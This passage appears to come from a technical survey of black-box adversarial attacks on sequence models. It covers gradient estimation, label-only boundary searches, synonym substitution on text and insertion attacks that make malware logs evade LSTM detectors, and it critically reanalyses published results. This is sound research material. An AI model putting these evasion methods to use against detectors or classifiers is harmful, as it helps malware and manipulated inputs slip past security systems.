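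The tree can also discard steps that matter. In a toy model with h_t = −0.9·h_{t−1} + x_t, the slopes of the final state with respect to the last two readings are −0.9 and 1. Raising the last reading by 0.1 moves the final state by 0.1, but raising both readings by 0.1 moves it by only 0.01, so a region containing just these two would get a low score.

### Results on UWave

Ding and colleagues report detailed results for UWave, a dataset of hand gestures recorded by accelerometers. Each series has 315 steps, three channels and one of eight labels. Of the five victim models, the LSTM and the bidirectional recurrent network (BiRNN) are recurrent, the CNN and TCN are convolutional, and DynamicConv is a self-attention model. The table gives the success rates of the attacks that use the victim's scores.

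| Attack | BiRNN | LSTM | CNN | TCN | DynamicConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.1% | 5.7% | 17.1% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| SPSA | 14.8% | 19.3% | 98.9% | 40.9% | 51.1% |
| AutoZOOM | 18.2% | 19.3% | 100% | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| BlackTreeS | 26.1% | 27.3% | 100% | 60.2% | 73.9% |

BlackTreeS did best on both recurrent models, though about three-quarters of its attacks on them failed. On the CNN, it and AutoZOOM always succeeded.

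The test set has only 88 series. BlackTreeS succeeded on 24 of them against the LSTM and 23 against the BiRNN, seven more than AutoZOOM in each case. If two equally good attacks were run on independent samples of this size, their success counts would differ by seven or more about one time in five. BlackTreeS did better on all four models other than the CNN, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Ding and colleagues give no query counts for the attacks, so BlackTreeS may have used more queries than AutoZOOM.

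The NES results look unreliable. NES and SPSA differ mainly in how they draw their random directions, and Uesato and colleagues considered the choice between such methods relatively unimportant. The gap between 17.1% and 98.9% on the same CNN is probably due more to the settings than to NES itself.

### Why random directions did worse on recurrent models

Ding and colleagues attribute the problem to the gradient estimates. They argue that a joint estimate, which changes all the values at once, becomes inaccurate because recurrent networks contain many non-linear operations and products of variables. Their example is f(x) = x_1·x_2, whose gradient is (x_2, x_1).

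At x = (3, 1), the true slopes are 1 and 3. With a very small step, the direction (+1, −1) gives the estimate (−2, 2), which is far from the true slopes. The direction (+1, +1) gives (4, 4), and the average of the two estimates is (1, 3), the true gradient. The error in each estimate is the same noise as in the toy alarm, not an effect of the product, because the linear function x_1 + 3·x_2 gives the same two estimates. An attacker can reduce this noise by averaging over more directions.

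The error analysis by Tu and colleagues supports this reading. Their bound on the error of a joint estimate also holds for non-convex functions, and the function's curvature appears only in a term that shrinks with the step size. The rest of the bound depends on the number of values, the number of directions, a scaling constant and the size of the gradient. Curvature could still distort the estimates if the steps were large.

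Ding and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss after a series of estimated steps. The limit increases with the number of values and with a constant they describe as the largest norm of the gradient. They expect this constant to be larger for recurrent networks than for convolutional ones, but a higher limit does not mean that the attack does worse. By their own reckoning, the limit is usually above zero, so it does not guarantee any progress. The proof, however, uses the constant as a limit on how fast the gradient can change. This differs from the gradient's largest norm, because a steep linear function has a large gradient that never changes.

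Their measurements are more informative because they compared the estimates with the true gradient, which they could compute after training the victim models themselves. Accuracy measures how well the estimates identify the 50 positions with the largest slopes, and error is the root-mean-square difference from the true gradient.

| Estimate | BiRNN: accuracy | BiRNN: error | CNN: accuracy | CNN: error |
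|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each value separately | 96.1% | 0.060 | 92.2% | 0.388 |
| Whole regions | 87.8% | – | 81.1% | – |
| Joint (SPSA) | 76.4% | 0.138 | 75.4% | 0.891 |

Joint estimates had 2.3 times the error of separate estimates on both the BiRNN and the CNN, and they identified the top positions about equally well on the two models. But the same method succeeded on 98.9% of series against the CNN and 14.8% against the BiRNN, so inaccurate estimates cannot explain most of that difference.

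The accuracy figures may also make the joint estimates look better than they were. Ding and colleagues do not define accuracy. If it is the share of all 315 steps correctly classified as inside or outside the top 50, random guessing would score about 73%.

A simpler explanation is that these recurrent models were hard to push towards a chosen label within the permitted change. Even white-box PGD, which uses the exact gradient, succeeded on only about 22% of the series against each of them. Small gradients could be one reason. Even with separate estimates, the estimation errors on the BiRNN were less than a sixth of those on the CNN, as one would expect if the BiRNN's gradients were much smaller. Smaller gradients would be the opposite of what the theorem's interpretation assumes.

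### Tree search against random positions

To test the tree search, Ding and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of the same number of positions and kept the rest of the attack unchanged. The table shows the average success rate over all five models. Climate and Eye are smaller classification datasets with three and two labels, respectively.

| Dataset | Tree search | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
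| UWave | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| Climate | 70.3% | 50.3% |
| Eye | 93.8% | 82.3% |

Finding the right positions clearly helps, but the averages do not show how much it helps on recurrent models. On UWave, the two recurrent models contribute less than 11 points to the 57.5% average. Even if attacks at random positions had always failed against these two, most of the 30-point drop would still come from the other three models.

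In one UWave series that Ding and colleagues plotted, the attack on the BiRNN changed steps near the beginning and the end, while the attacks on the CNN and DynamicConv changed steps in the middle. This fits the way a change's effect on the hidden state fades as the network reads more steps. The BiRNN reads the series in both directions, so a change near either end comes late in one pass, and its effect has fewer steps in which to fade.

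### Larger steps and learned positions

An attacker can also learn which values matter while estimating their gradients. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, tested several versions of ZOO on ten dataset-model pairs, with a limit of 2,000 queries. Seven of the pairs use models that combine an LSTM with a convolutional network, and the other three use models with no recurrent layer. The average success rates cover all ten pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about recurrent models.

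The original ZOO succeeded on 50% of attempts and AutoZOOM on 60%. ZOO's small step η of 0.0001 limited its success because it often left the score unchanged, which made the slope estimate exactly zero. Shen and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, a common activation function that is flat for all negative inputs. A service that rounds its confidence scores to two decimal places would cause the same problem, because such a small step would almost never change the reported score. Starting with a larger step raised the success rate to 72% and used 25% fewer queries than ZOO.

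Separate estimates beat AutoZOOM's joint estimates once the step was large enough, but did worse with the original step. This partly agrees with the better results of BlackTreeS.

Another version weights each value based on the slopes found so far and uses the weights to decide which value to try next. When attacking many series in a row, it also favours positions it changed in earlier successful attacks. It succeeded in 74% of attempts. Adding the larger step and a procedure that removes the smallest changes one by one raised the success rate to 76%. The combined attack changed 65% fewer values than AutoZOOM and used 25% fewer queries.

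Reusing positions makes sense for a recurrent model that makes its prediction at the end of a series, because the last steps tend to matter in every input. BlackTreeS starts each search from scratch, so it uses more queries to find them again.

### SimBA on newer sequence models

Sokerin and colleagues included SimBA in their 2025 tests of four time-series classifiers: a convolutional network, a transformer, the state space model S4, and RNNAttention, which combines a recurrent network with attention. SimBA changed one reading at a time and generally had to run for at least 1,300 iterations before they measured its effect, compared with 40 for the gradient attacks. For some models, they say, it needed too many iterations to be effective. They report its results only in a chart, without separate figures for each model.

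With that many iterations, SimBA also has to return to the same readings many times. A series in GunPoint, one of their six datasets, has only 150. The original limit on the total change, √T·ε, assumes that SimBA uses each direction only once, so repeated steps in the same direction can exceed it.

The other recent evidence comes from forecasting models without a recurrent hidden state. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six large pretrained forecasters with SimBA and ZOO, and used PGD on the four that allow gradient attacks. Overall, PGD did the most damage, followed by SimBA and then ZOO. On TimesFM, the most vulnerable model, SimBA increased the forecast error by 96% to 399%, depending on the dataset. On UniTS, the increase was at most 23%.

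ZOO came last partly because it was limited to 500 queries. The models received 128 past readings, so a two-sided estimate of the full gradient takes 256 queries. ZOO could make fewer than two such estimates, while PGD took 300 steps with exact gradients.

SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets against TimeMoE, a model that sends each input through only some of its sub-networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this routing disrupts the gradient. If so, a search that only compares scores can work when following the gradient does not.

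They also tried three sets of directions for SimBA. Wavelets, which change a short stretch of the series in a fixed pattern, did the most damage. Single readings came second, and smooth waves came last even though they had needed the fewest queries on images. This suggests that SimBA's speed on images doesn't reliably predict its speed on sequences.

When Zhang and colleagues allowed changes to only part of the input, they changed the most recent readings rather than searching for the best positions, because gradients had shown that the models were most sensitive to the readings closest to the forecast. An attacker could also start with the most recent inputs on a recurrent model that produces its output at the end of the sequence, and use the first queries to estimate gradients there instead of searching for positions.

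## Search when the model returns only a label

On the toy alarm, SimBA's first step lowered the final state from 0.1 to 0.05, but the alarm still went off, so an attacker who sees only the label would have discarded the change. Gradient estimates fail for the same reason. If the model gives x + η·v and x − η·v the same label, the measured difference is zero, so the estimated slope is too.

Most label-only attacks start from an input with a different label, however far it is from the original, and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays different. The attacker tries to reduce the distance between the two inputs, which it can calculate without querying the model. It needs queries only to check whether each step went too far.

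The search often starts from an input that is not adversarial, such as a genuine series from another class that the model labels correctly. The attack succeeds only once that series is close enough to the original that the original's label would be correct for it.

### A binary search between two series

The toy alarm goes off on the original readings, (0.4, 0.6, 0.3). Suppose the attacker also has a series that leaves it silent, (0, 0.9, 0.3). The output changes somewhere on the straight line between the two, and the attacker can find that point by repeatedly testing the middle of the stretch that still contains the change. In the table, a blend of 0 is the original series and a blend of 1 is the silent one, and the attacker sees only the last column.

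| Query | Blend | Readings | Final state | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.200, 0.750, 0.3) | −0.025 | Silent |
| 2 | 0.25 | (0.300, 0.675, 0.3) | 0.038 | Goes off |
| 3 | 0.375 | (0.250, 0.713, 0.3) | 0.006 | Goes off |
| 4 | 0.438 | (0.225, 0.731, 0.3) | −0.009 | Silent |
| 5 | 0.406 | (0.238, 0.722, 0.3) | −0.002 | Silent |

The true crossing point is at 0.4. Each query halves the uncertainty, so ten queries would locate it to within 0.1% of the line's length.

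After five queries, the Euclidean distance from the original has fallen from 0.5 to 0.203. The smallest change that silences the alarm has a length of 0.087. The search can't find it because every blend of the two series has the same last reading, and that reading matters most. To do better, the attacker has to try series that aren't blends of these two.

### Boundary Attack

Boundary Attack, the method that Brendel and colleagues introduced, leaves the line by trial and error. Each round has two parts:

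1. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and query the result. If the label is no longer wrong, undo the step.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original and query again. Keep this step too if the label stays wrong.

Suppose the attack has reached the last series in the table. A sideways step to (0.245, 0.721, 0.25) keeps the distance at 0.203 and doesn't set off the alarm. Moving a tenth of the way towards the original then reduces the distance to 0.183, still without setting off the alarm. If the sideways step had raised the last reading to 0.35 instead of lowering it, the alarm would have gone off and the attacker would have had to try again.

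The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the random sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that size, so the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward steps in a similar way and stops when their size is close to zero.

This search takes many queries. On an image classifier, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million before the attack converged, though far fewer were enough to make the change nearly invisible. The same procedure works with any yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether a transcript contains more than a certain number of wrong words.

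### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack learns nothing from a rejected step, although the rejection suggests that the opposite direction would have worked. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes to estimate a gradient. At a point x on the boundary, they draw B random directions u of length 1 and query a small step δ along each:

estimate = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δ·u) · u.

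Here φ is +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is right again. The attack multiplies each direction by its φ and averages the results, which gives a direction pointing away from the boundary into the region where the label is wrong. If one of the two outcomes is more common, the attack first subtracts the average φ from each value to make the estimate less noisy.

If the boundary is flat and the input has many values, an estimate from these votes needs only about 1.6 times as many random directions as an equally accurate estimate from exact slopes. The votes are useful only at the boundary, because elsewhere all the nearby inputs get the same label.

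Each round of HopSkipJump starts with a binary search towards the original input to find the boundary, then estimates a direction and steps along it. In round t, it first tries a step equal to the current distance to the original divided by √t. If the model still returns the right label, the attack halves the step until the label is wrong.

On the toy alarm, the first binary search ends at (0.238, 0.722, 0.3). Suppose the votes give the exact direction, which is (−0.22, +0.44, −0.87). A step of 0.203 along it leads to (0.193, 0.811, 0.123), with a final state of −0.23. This series is further from the original but deeper in the silent region, which leaves room for the next binary search. That search ends near (0.338, 0.663, 0.247), 0.103 from the original. One round has removed most of the excess distance because the change now includes the last reading.

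The number of directions starts at 100 and grows with √t, so 1,000 queries allow about five rounds. On an image classifier for CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries the distances were 0.13 and 0.27. Targeted attacks needed more queries, and Chen and colleagues suggest that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the search in a poor solution.

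If a recurrent model's memory fades, the estimate's entries for the early readings of a long series are mostly noise. The attack still changes those readings, and the next binary search shrinks every change by the same proportion instead of removing the useless ones.

### Results on LSTM time-series classifiers

*TSFool* (2022) includes a rare test of Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump on recurrent models, using LSTM classifiers for ten sets of single-sensor time series. Leaving out the highest and lowest results, Boundary Attack succeeded on an average of 79.0% of series and HopSkipJump on 83.2%. Boundary Attack changed the series by about 3.0% of the data's range and took 9 seconds per series, compared with about 3.9% and 12 seconds for HopSkipJump.

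These success rates probably understate both attacks. On four of the six two-class datasets, HopSkipJump's success rate equals the LSTM's accuracy before the attack, for example 74.0% on ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings, and 93.3% on GunPoint. This would happen if the attack flipped every label, including those already wrong, and the study counted only labels that were wrong at the end. If so, HopSkipJump succeeded on every series in those four datasets that the LSTM had classified correctly.

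Boundary Attack made smaller changes than HopSkipJump here, unlike on images. The study doesn't report query counts, so one attack may have used far more queries than the other. HopSkipJump ran for 50 rounds, which would take about 24,000 queries per series with the batch sizes that Chen and colleagues recommend. A researcher testing their own model can easily run that many, but an outsider querying a monitored service probably can't.

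Some queries are also riskier than others. On the toy alarm, only a query that sets off the alarm risks alerting an operator. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) adapts both the boundary search and the gradient estimate to such differences, and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings, in tests on image classifiers. A more recent paper on label-only search is *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

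### Working back from random synonyms

A text attacker can change many words in a review and then undo most of the changes, but can't blend two reviews. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes a three-stage method.

In the first stage, the attacker randomly selects up to 30% of the words and replaces them one by one with random synonyms, stopping as soon as the label changes. Each synonym comes from the word's 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space and must have the same part of speech.

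The second stage reduces the search space. The attacker restores each original word separately and notes which restorations leave the label wrong. The attacker then uses a sentence-encoding model to rank these restorations by how similar they make the text to the original, and applies them in that order, stopping before the label becomes correct again.

The third stage is a genetic algorithm with a population of 30. Its fitness score is the similarity to the original text, which the attacker can measure without queries, whereas the attack of Alzantot and colleagues uses the victim's confidence. The attacker uses the label only to decide which texts may stay in the population. To mutate a text, the attacker tries changing one of the replaced words back to the original. If that makes the label right, the attacker tries the other synonyms and keeps the one that gives the highest similarity while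 the label stays wrong.

The model labels the earlier sentence "The cast is great and the songs are lovely, but the script is simply dull" as negative. Suppose the random start changes "great" to "superb", "lovely" to "delightful", "script" to "screenplay" and "dull" to "drab", and the label becomes positive. Restoring "script" leaves the label positive, so the search keeps the original word. Restoring any of the other three makes the label negative again.

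The third stage might then replace "delightful" with "charming". In the earlier example, this gave a confidence of 0.49 in "positive", just short of flipping the label, but a label-only attacker has to treat it like any other failure.

### Results on LSTM text classifiers

Maheshwary and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM on the same texts that Jin and colleagues had used for TextFooler, an attack that uses the model's confidence. The Yahoo dataset contains questions and answers sorted into ten topics.

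| Dataset | Accuracy before | Label-only: accuracy after | Label-only: words changed | TextFooler: accuracy after | TextFooler: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.7% | 2.8% | 12.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| AG's News | 91.3% | 4.1% | 12.9% | 3.8% | 18.6% |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 3.2% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| IMDB | 89.8% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Yahoo | 73.7% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 16.6% | 18.4% |

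The label-only attack did about as well as TextFooler on four of the datasets and much better on Yahoo, and it changed fewer words on all five. It has less information, but it keeps improving the text after the label flips, whereas TextFooler stops. In tests on BERT, the random start alone changed 20.1% of the words in IMDB reviews. Adding the second stage lowered this to 6.0%, and all three stages together lowered it to 3.1%.

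Maheshwary and colleagues don't say how many queries the extra work takes. Mutating one word can take up to 51 queries, one for the original word and one for each synonym. The search can mutate each position up to 25 times, so a text with three changed words could need about 3,800 queries for mutations alone.

In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reran the method on an LSTM with a limit of 1,000 queries, and most of its advantage disappeared. The method changed 14.5% of the words on MR and 17.9% on AG's News. TextFooler changed only slightly more, with an average of 126 queries on MR and 273 on AG's News. An attacker who can see confidence scores therefore has little reason to ignore them when queries are limited.

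HQA-Attack makes better use of the same 1,000 queries. It recalculates the similarity ranking after restoring each word, since each restoration changes the text around the others. It then tests a few random synonyms for each remaining word, rather than all 50, and uses the best one to choose a direction in the embedding space. On the LSTM, it changed 11.3% of the words on both MR and AG's News.

The attacks that Liu and colleagues compared all begin with the same random replacements, so they have the same success rate. On AG's News, those replacements alone cut the LSTM's accuracy to 5.7%. The remaining queries only improve the text. Success rate is therefore a poor measure of these searches, as it is for Boundary Attack.

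The share of results that are valid adversarial inputs is less certain. Evaluators gave 96% of Maheshwary and colleagues' altered IMDB reviews the same label as the originals. When Liu and colleagues repeated the attack with 1,000 queries, volunteers correctly classified only 84.4% of the altered reviews and 88.6% of those from HQA-Attack. Both evaluations used texts altered to fool BERT, and no similar check exists for the LSTM results.

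### Several attacks in a row

Different attacks fail on different texts, so an attacker might try several. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) looked for the best sequence of three attacks from a set of seven label-only attacks. They compared sequences on 100 short film reviews with BERT as the victim. The best sequence was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard and TextHacker, and they used it unchanged on other models and datasets. Each attack starts again from the original text with whatever remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries.

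OASIS raises the share of texts that an attacker can change successfully within the same query limit, but it doesn't lower the number of queries needed for a given text. The table shows success rates against an LSTM.

| Dataset | OASIS | Best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 38.7% | 29.6% |
| AG's News | 42.5% | 42.2% |
| Yahoo | 66.1% | 62.2% |
| Yelp | 89.3% | 81.4% |

The gain ranges from almost nothing to 9.1 percentage points. On SST-2, an existing hand-made combination of two attacks reached 35.2%, so the search for a better sequence accounts for only part of the improvement.

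Choosing the sequence also takes queries, but these go to the attacker's own BERT model, not the victim. There are only 210 ordered sequences of three attacks chosen from seven. With 100 texts and up to 1,000 queries per text, testing every sequence would take at most 21 million queries. The genetic search used a population of 30 sequences for up to ten generations, so it may not have saved many queries compared with testing them all.

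These success rates are lower than the earlier ones because the rules are stricter. An altered text counts as a success only if at most 10% of its words have changed and its similarity score is at least 0.9. In tests by Liu and colleagues on AG's News, HQA-Attack's altered texts had an average similarity of 0.75, so many of them would score below 0.9.

### Event logs that can only grow

In some event logs, an attacker can add entries but can't remove any. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) studies such a case, in which classifiers read a log of a program's requests to the operating system and label it malicious or harmless. Removing entries could stop the program from working, so the allowed set A(x) contains only logs that keep all the original entries in their original order.

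The classifiers read the log in windows of 140 entries and flag the whole log if they flag any window. The search may insert up to 70 entries per window. It can start with no insertions and add them, or start with 70 and remove them.

One option is to insert a single entry at a random position, query the model, and repeat until the label changes. Without scores, a query that leaves the label unchanged shows only that the insertions so far are not enough.

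The other option is to insert many entries before the first query and then remove some of them. If the label is wrong, the attacker removes a random half of the inserted entries and queries again. If that makes the label right, the attacker tries removing the other half instead. If removing either half makes the label right, the attacker restores some of the removed entries until the label is wrong again.

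Suppose 64 insertions flip the label, and so do 32 of them, but neither half of those 32 is enough. Adding 8 insertions back to one of the halves flips the label again, which leaves 24 insertions after five queries. Adding them one at a time would have taken 24 queries, even if they were equally well chosen. The procedure resembles the binary search between two series, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest change, because a different random half might have worked.

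Rosenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches on an LSTM with a budget of 200 queries. They drew the inserted entries either at random or from a model trained to imitate harmless logs.

| Inserted entries | Access | One at a time | Cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Score-based | 67.6% | 79.7% |
| Random | Label-only | 21.3% | 42.3% |
| Imitating harmless logs | Score-based | 82.7% | 97.5% |
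| Imitating harmless logs | Label-only | 44.2% | 88.0% |

Rosenberg and colleagues report the best success rates, 98% for attacks with scores and 88% for attacks without them. Cutting back about doubled the success rate of the label-only search but added only 12 to 15 percentage points when scores were available. This makes sense because a score already shows which single insertions help. More queries helped the label-only search much less than cutting back did, and with half the query budget, the search with cutting back still succeeded 82.2% of the time.

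The label-only search, with cutting back and imitated entries, also worked on other victims:

| Victim | Success rate | Entries added |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional RNN | 89.9% | 7.6% |
| LSTM | 88.0% | 22.2% |
| Deep LSTM | 90.0% | 22.7% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 76.0% | 22.2% |
| GRU | 89.6% | 21.5% |
| Convolutional network | 90.0% | 4.1% |
| Random forest | 89.4% | 5.2% |
| Support vector machine | 60.2% | 3.8% |
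| Gradient-boosted trees | 58.8% | 14.0% |
| Logistic regression | 58.6% | 4.4% |

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks are vulnerable because their hidden state makes them sensitive to the context of each entry. That can't be the whole explanation, since the random forest and the convolutional network have no hidden state and were just as easy to fool. The bidirectional LSTM was harder to fool than the other recurrent models, but reading in both directions doesn't explain this, because the plain bidirectional network does the same and was no harder to fool.

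Inserted entries also push later ones into the next window, which might break up an informative pattern. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this an unlikely cause. An LSTM with windows of only 100 entries was almost as accurate as the original, at 96.8% compared with 97.6%.

Rosenberg and colleagues set the same limit of 200 queries for every victim model, but they give the average number used only for the LSTM, and they give two different figures. The text gives 142.9 queries per log with imitated entries, while a table comparing ways of generating those entries lists 17.7. An average log has about 10,000 entries, or some 71 windows, and the published algorithm queries each window at least once. The lower figure is so small that it can't cover a whole log of average length, and it may refer to a single window. Rosenberg and colleagues did not test the attack against defences, which they left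 to later work.

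## Search through a substitute model or an extracted automaton

In the searches described so far, the attacker uses queries to alter one input, then starts over with the next. An attacker with many inputs to alter can instead use queries to learn how the victim model behaves in general. The usual way is to train a substitute model on the victim's outputs, attack the substitute with white-box methods, and submit the altered inputs to the victim. The attacker queries the victim only to get training labels and to submit the altered inputs, and label-only access is enough for both. The attack works if inputs that fool the substitute also fool the victim, which researchers call transfer.

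Suppose an attacker has built a substitute for the toy alarm. The real alarm goes off when 0.25·x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + x_3 is above zero, and the substitute has learned 0.2·x_1 − 0.5·x_2 + 0.8·x_3. On the readings (0.4, 0.6, 0.3), the real score is 0.1 and the substitute's is 0.02, so both go off. A gradient-sign step of 0.02 lowers the substitute's score to −0.01 and silences it, but the real score falls only to 0.065. A step of 0.06 silences both. The step direction computed from the substitute also works on the real alarm, but the attacker has to take a larger step than the substitute requires.

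### Imitating classifiers of event logs

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) describe *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack Against RNNs* as the first study of transfer between recurrent models. As in the group's later label-only attack, the targets are malware classifiers that read event logs, and the attacker may add entries but not remove any.

The attacker starts with a small, varied set of logs. In each round, the victim labels the logs, the attacker retrains the substitute on them, and the attacker doubles the set by adding a copy of each log, shifted in the direction that most changes the substitute's output. These copies help the attacker find where the victim's label changes. Starting from 100 logs, six rounds give 3,200 logs and take 3,200 queries. Sixteen direct attacks at 200 queries each would take the same number, so the method saves queries only for an attacker with many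 logs to alter.

To alter a log, the attacker picks positions at random, uses the substitute's gradient to choose what to insert, and stops when the victim's label changes. The attacker must query the victim after every insertion to check the label, so the attack combines transfer with label-only search.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the attack worked on plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs, and their bidirectional and deep versions. It also worked on models without a hidden state, including convolutional networks, random forests and support vector machines.

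They explain this by arguing that attacks should transfer from complex models to simpler ones. A feed-forward network is a recurrent network whose hidden-state weights are zero, and a linear support vector machine is equivalent to a single artificial neuron. If both models learn from enough data, their decision boundaries should be close to the ideal one and therefore to each other. This argument depends more on the amount of data than on how the models are related, because two models trained on a few dozen examples can disagree about most unusual inputs even if one design is a special case of the other. The victim models in this study learned from a collection of 500,000 programs.

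### A network that generates the changes

Hu and Tan (2018), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN Based Malware Detection Algorithms*, train a second recurrent network, the generator, to choose what to insert, instead of running a search for each log. The substitute model provides the gradients for training the generator, and the victim model continues to label the generator's output to keep the substitute accurate. Once trained, the generator can alter a new log without querying the victim.

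They tested it on six LSTM classifiers, using about 180,000 programs and separate training data for the attacker and the victims. The victims detected 90.7% to 93.5% of the malicious logs in the test set before the attack, and 0.5% to 3.0% after it. Each victim failed to detect at least 96.7% of the logs it had previously detected.

Hu and Tan used a bidirectional LSTM with attention as the substitute because it can represent the simpler designs. Using the same design as the victim brought no advantage. The victim with this design recognised 3.0% of the altered logs, the highest share of the six victims, while a one-directional LSTM with attention recognised only 0.5%.

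The conditions behind these results favored the attacker. Hu and Tan tuned the attack separately for each victim and do not report how many queries the training took. The generator could also insert an entry after every original one, which would double the length of a log. A penalty discouraged insertions, but they do not report how many the generator made.

### Little transfer on time series

Ding and colleagues included a substitute-model attack in their tests on UWave, a set of hand gestures with eight labels. The attack succeeded on six of the 88 test series (6.8%) against the LSTM and two (2.3%) against the bidirectional network. These successes may not be due to the attack at all. If a model misclassifies 15% of series and spreads its errors evenly over the seven wrong labels, it already gives about 2% of series the attacker's target label.

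Ding and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the variety of time-series classifiers, which they say makes the victim's behaviour hard to imitate. However, they infer the poor imitation from that low rate and do not report how often the substitute and the victim agreed. The victims were also hard to attack by any method, since even white-box PGD succeeded on only about 22% of series against each. Against the convolutional network, PGD succeeded on 58.0% of series and the substitute attack on 33.0%.

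The transfer test in *TSFool* appears to do better, with an average success rate of 19.54% against LSTMs on ten datasets, but it did not use a model trained to imitate the LSTMs. The altered series came from a public collection made by attacking a ResNet, a convolutional network, without querying the LSTMs.

Even 19.54% is probably too high. The study seems to count every wrong label after the attack as a success, including labels that were wrong beforehand. For six of the datasets, the public collection has as many series as the test set, so its success rate can be compared with the LSTM's ordinary errors:

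| Dataset | Wrong before the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CBF (simulated series) | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| ItalyPowerDemand (electricity use) | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| PPOAG (bone outlines, three labels) | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| PPOC (bone outlines, two labels) | 21.3% | 15.8% |

The average error rate rose from 15.4% to 16.0%. On PPOC, the LSTM made fewer mistakes on the altered series than on the originals.

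The transferred changes did succeed 28.4% of the time on a small set of fragile inputs. These were series that the LSTMs had classified correctly but that lay close to series they had misclassified.

### Transfer on text with ten tries

SEP-Attack (Liu et al., 2026) reaches much higher rates on text, again without training on the victim's outputs. It replaces the single substitute with four other models trained for the same task. When the victim is an LSTM, these are three transformers (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) and a convolutional network, so none of them is recurrent.

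For each text, the attacker scores possible word changes by a weighted average of the four models' confidence in the correct label, relative to the next most likely label. Because the attacker doesn't know which of the four most resembles the victim, they repeat the search with four sets of weights, chosen to be as different as possible. Ten rounds with each set produce up to 40 altered texts.

The attacker then submits the ten texts that seem most likely to transfer. To rank them, the attacker swaps a few of the changed words for close synonyms and checks whether each text still fools the four models. A text that works only with one exact wording probably exploits a quirk of those models.

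The attack succeeds if any of the ten texts fools the victim. The table shows success rates against an LSTM for this attack, two earlier transfer methods, and the best direct search, which had 100 queries per text.

| Dataset | TextFooler on several models | General replacement rules | SEP-Attack | Best direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 26.2% | 49.5% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| AG's News | 6.4% | 23.5% | 63.2% | 50.7% |
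| Yelp | 30.0% | 52.8% | 93.6% | 61.4% |
| IMDB | 46.5% | 65.7% | 99.5% | 61.6% |

The advantage over direct search is largest on long reviews, where direct search may use most of its 100 queries before finding the important words.

SEP-Attack's two selection steps, the weighting and the final ranking, contribute little. On AG's News with BERT as the victim model, the full attack succeeded on 58.8% of texts, compared with 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the final ranking. For a text of 43 words, about the average for AG's News, the ranking tests only one synonym swap, which is hardly enough to distinguish a robust change from a lucky one.

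Having ten tries probably helps more. If each text independently had a 20% chance of fooling the victim, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. But the ten are versions of the same text and tend to fail together, so the gain is smaller.

The attacks transferred less well to large language models, which have less in common with the substitutes. Liu and colleagues report success rates of 32% to 42% on AG's News and 64% to 73% on Yelp against Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5.

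### Possible reasons for the gap

| Source | Input | What counts as success | Help from the victim | Success on recurrent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tan | Event logs | The other of two labels | Labels throughout training | At least 96.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Text | Any wrong label | Ten tries per text | 63.2% to 99.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | Sensor readings | One chosen label out of seven | Labels for training | 2.3% to 6.8% |
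| *TSFool* | Sensor readings, outlines and simulated series | Any wrong label | None | 19.5%, including earlier errors |

The result on UWave was low partly because the attack was targeted. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a large study in which untargeted attacks transferred easily to a second model, but targeted ones rarely produced the chosen label there. Targeting cannot explain the result in *TSFool*, where any wrong label counted as a success.

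Discrete inputs may make transfer easier because each change is large. A new word or log entry can move an input well past the victim's boundary even if the substitute's boundary is slightly off, as the larger step did with the toy alarm. For the public collection, however, the transferred changes were large enough but went in the wrong directions. They averaged 7.7% of the data's range, while HopSkipJump fooled the same LSTMs with changes of 3.9%.

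The amount of training data may matter more than how well the substitute imitates the victim. A poor imitation would produce wrong directions, but SEP-Attack does well with models that never imitated the victim. Hu and Tan's victims were trained on tens of thousands of logs, while the UWave victims were trained on 352 series and the LSTMs in *TSFool* on between 30 and 600. Two models trained on so few examples can agree on ordinary inputs and still have quite different boundaries.

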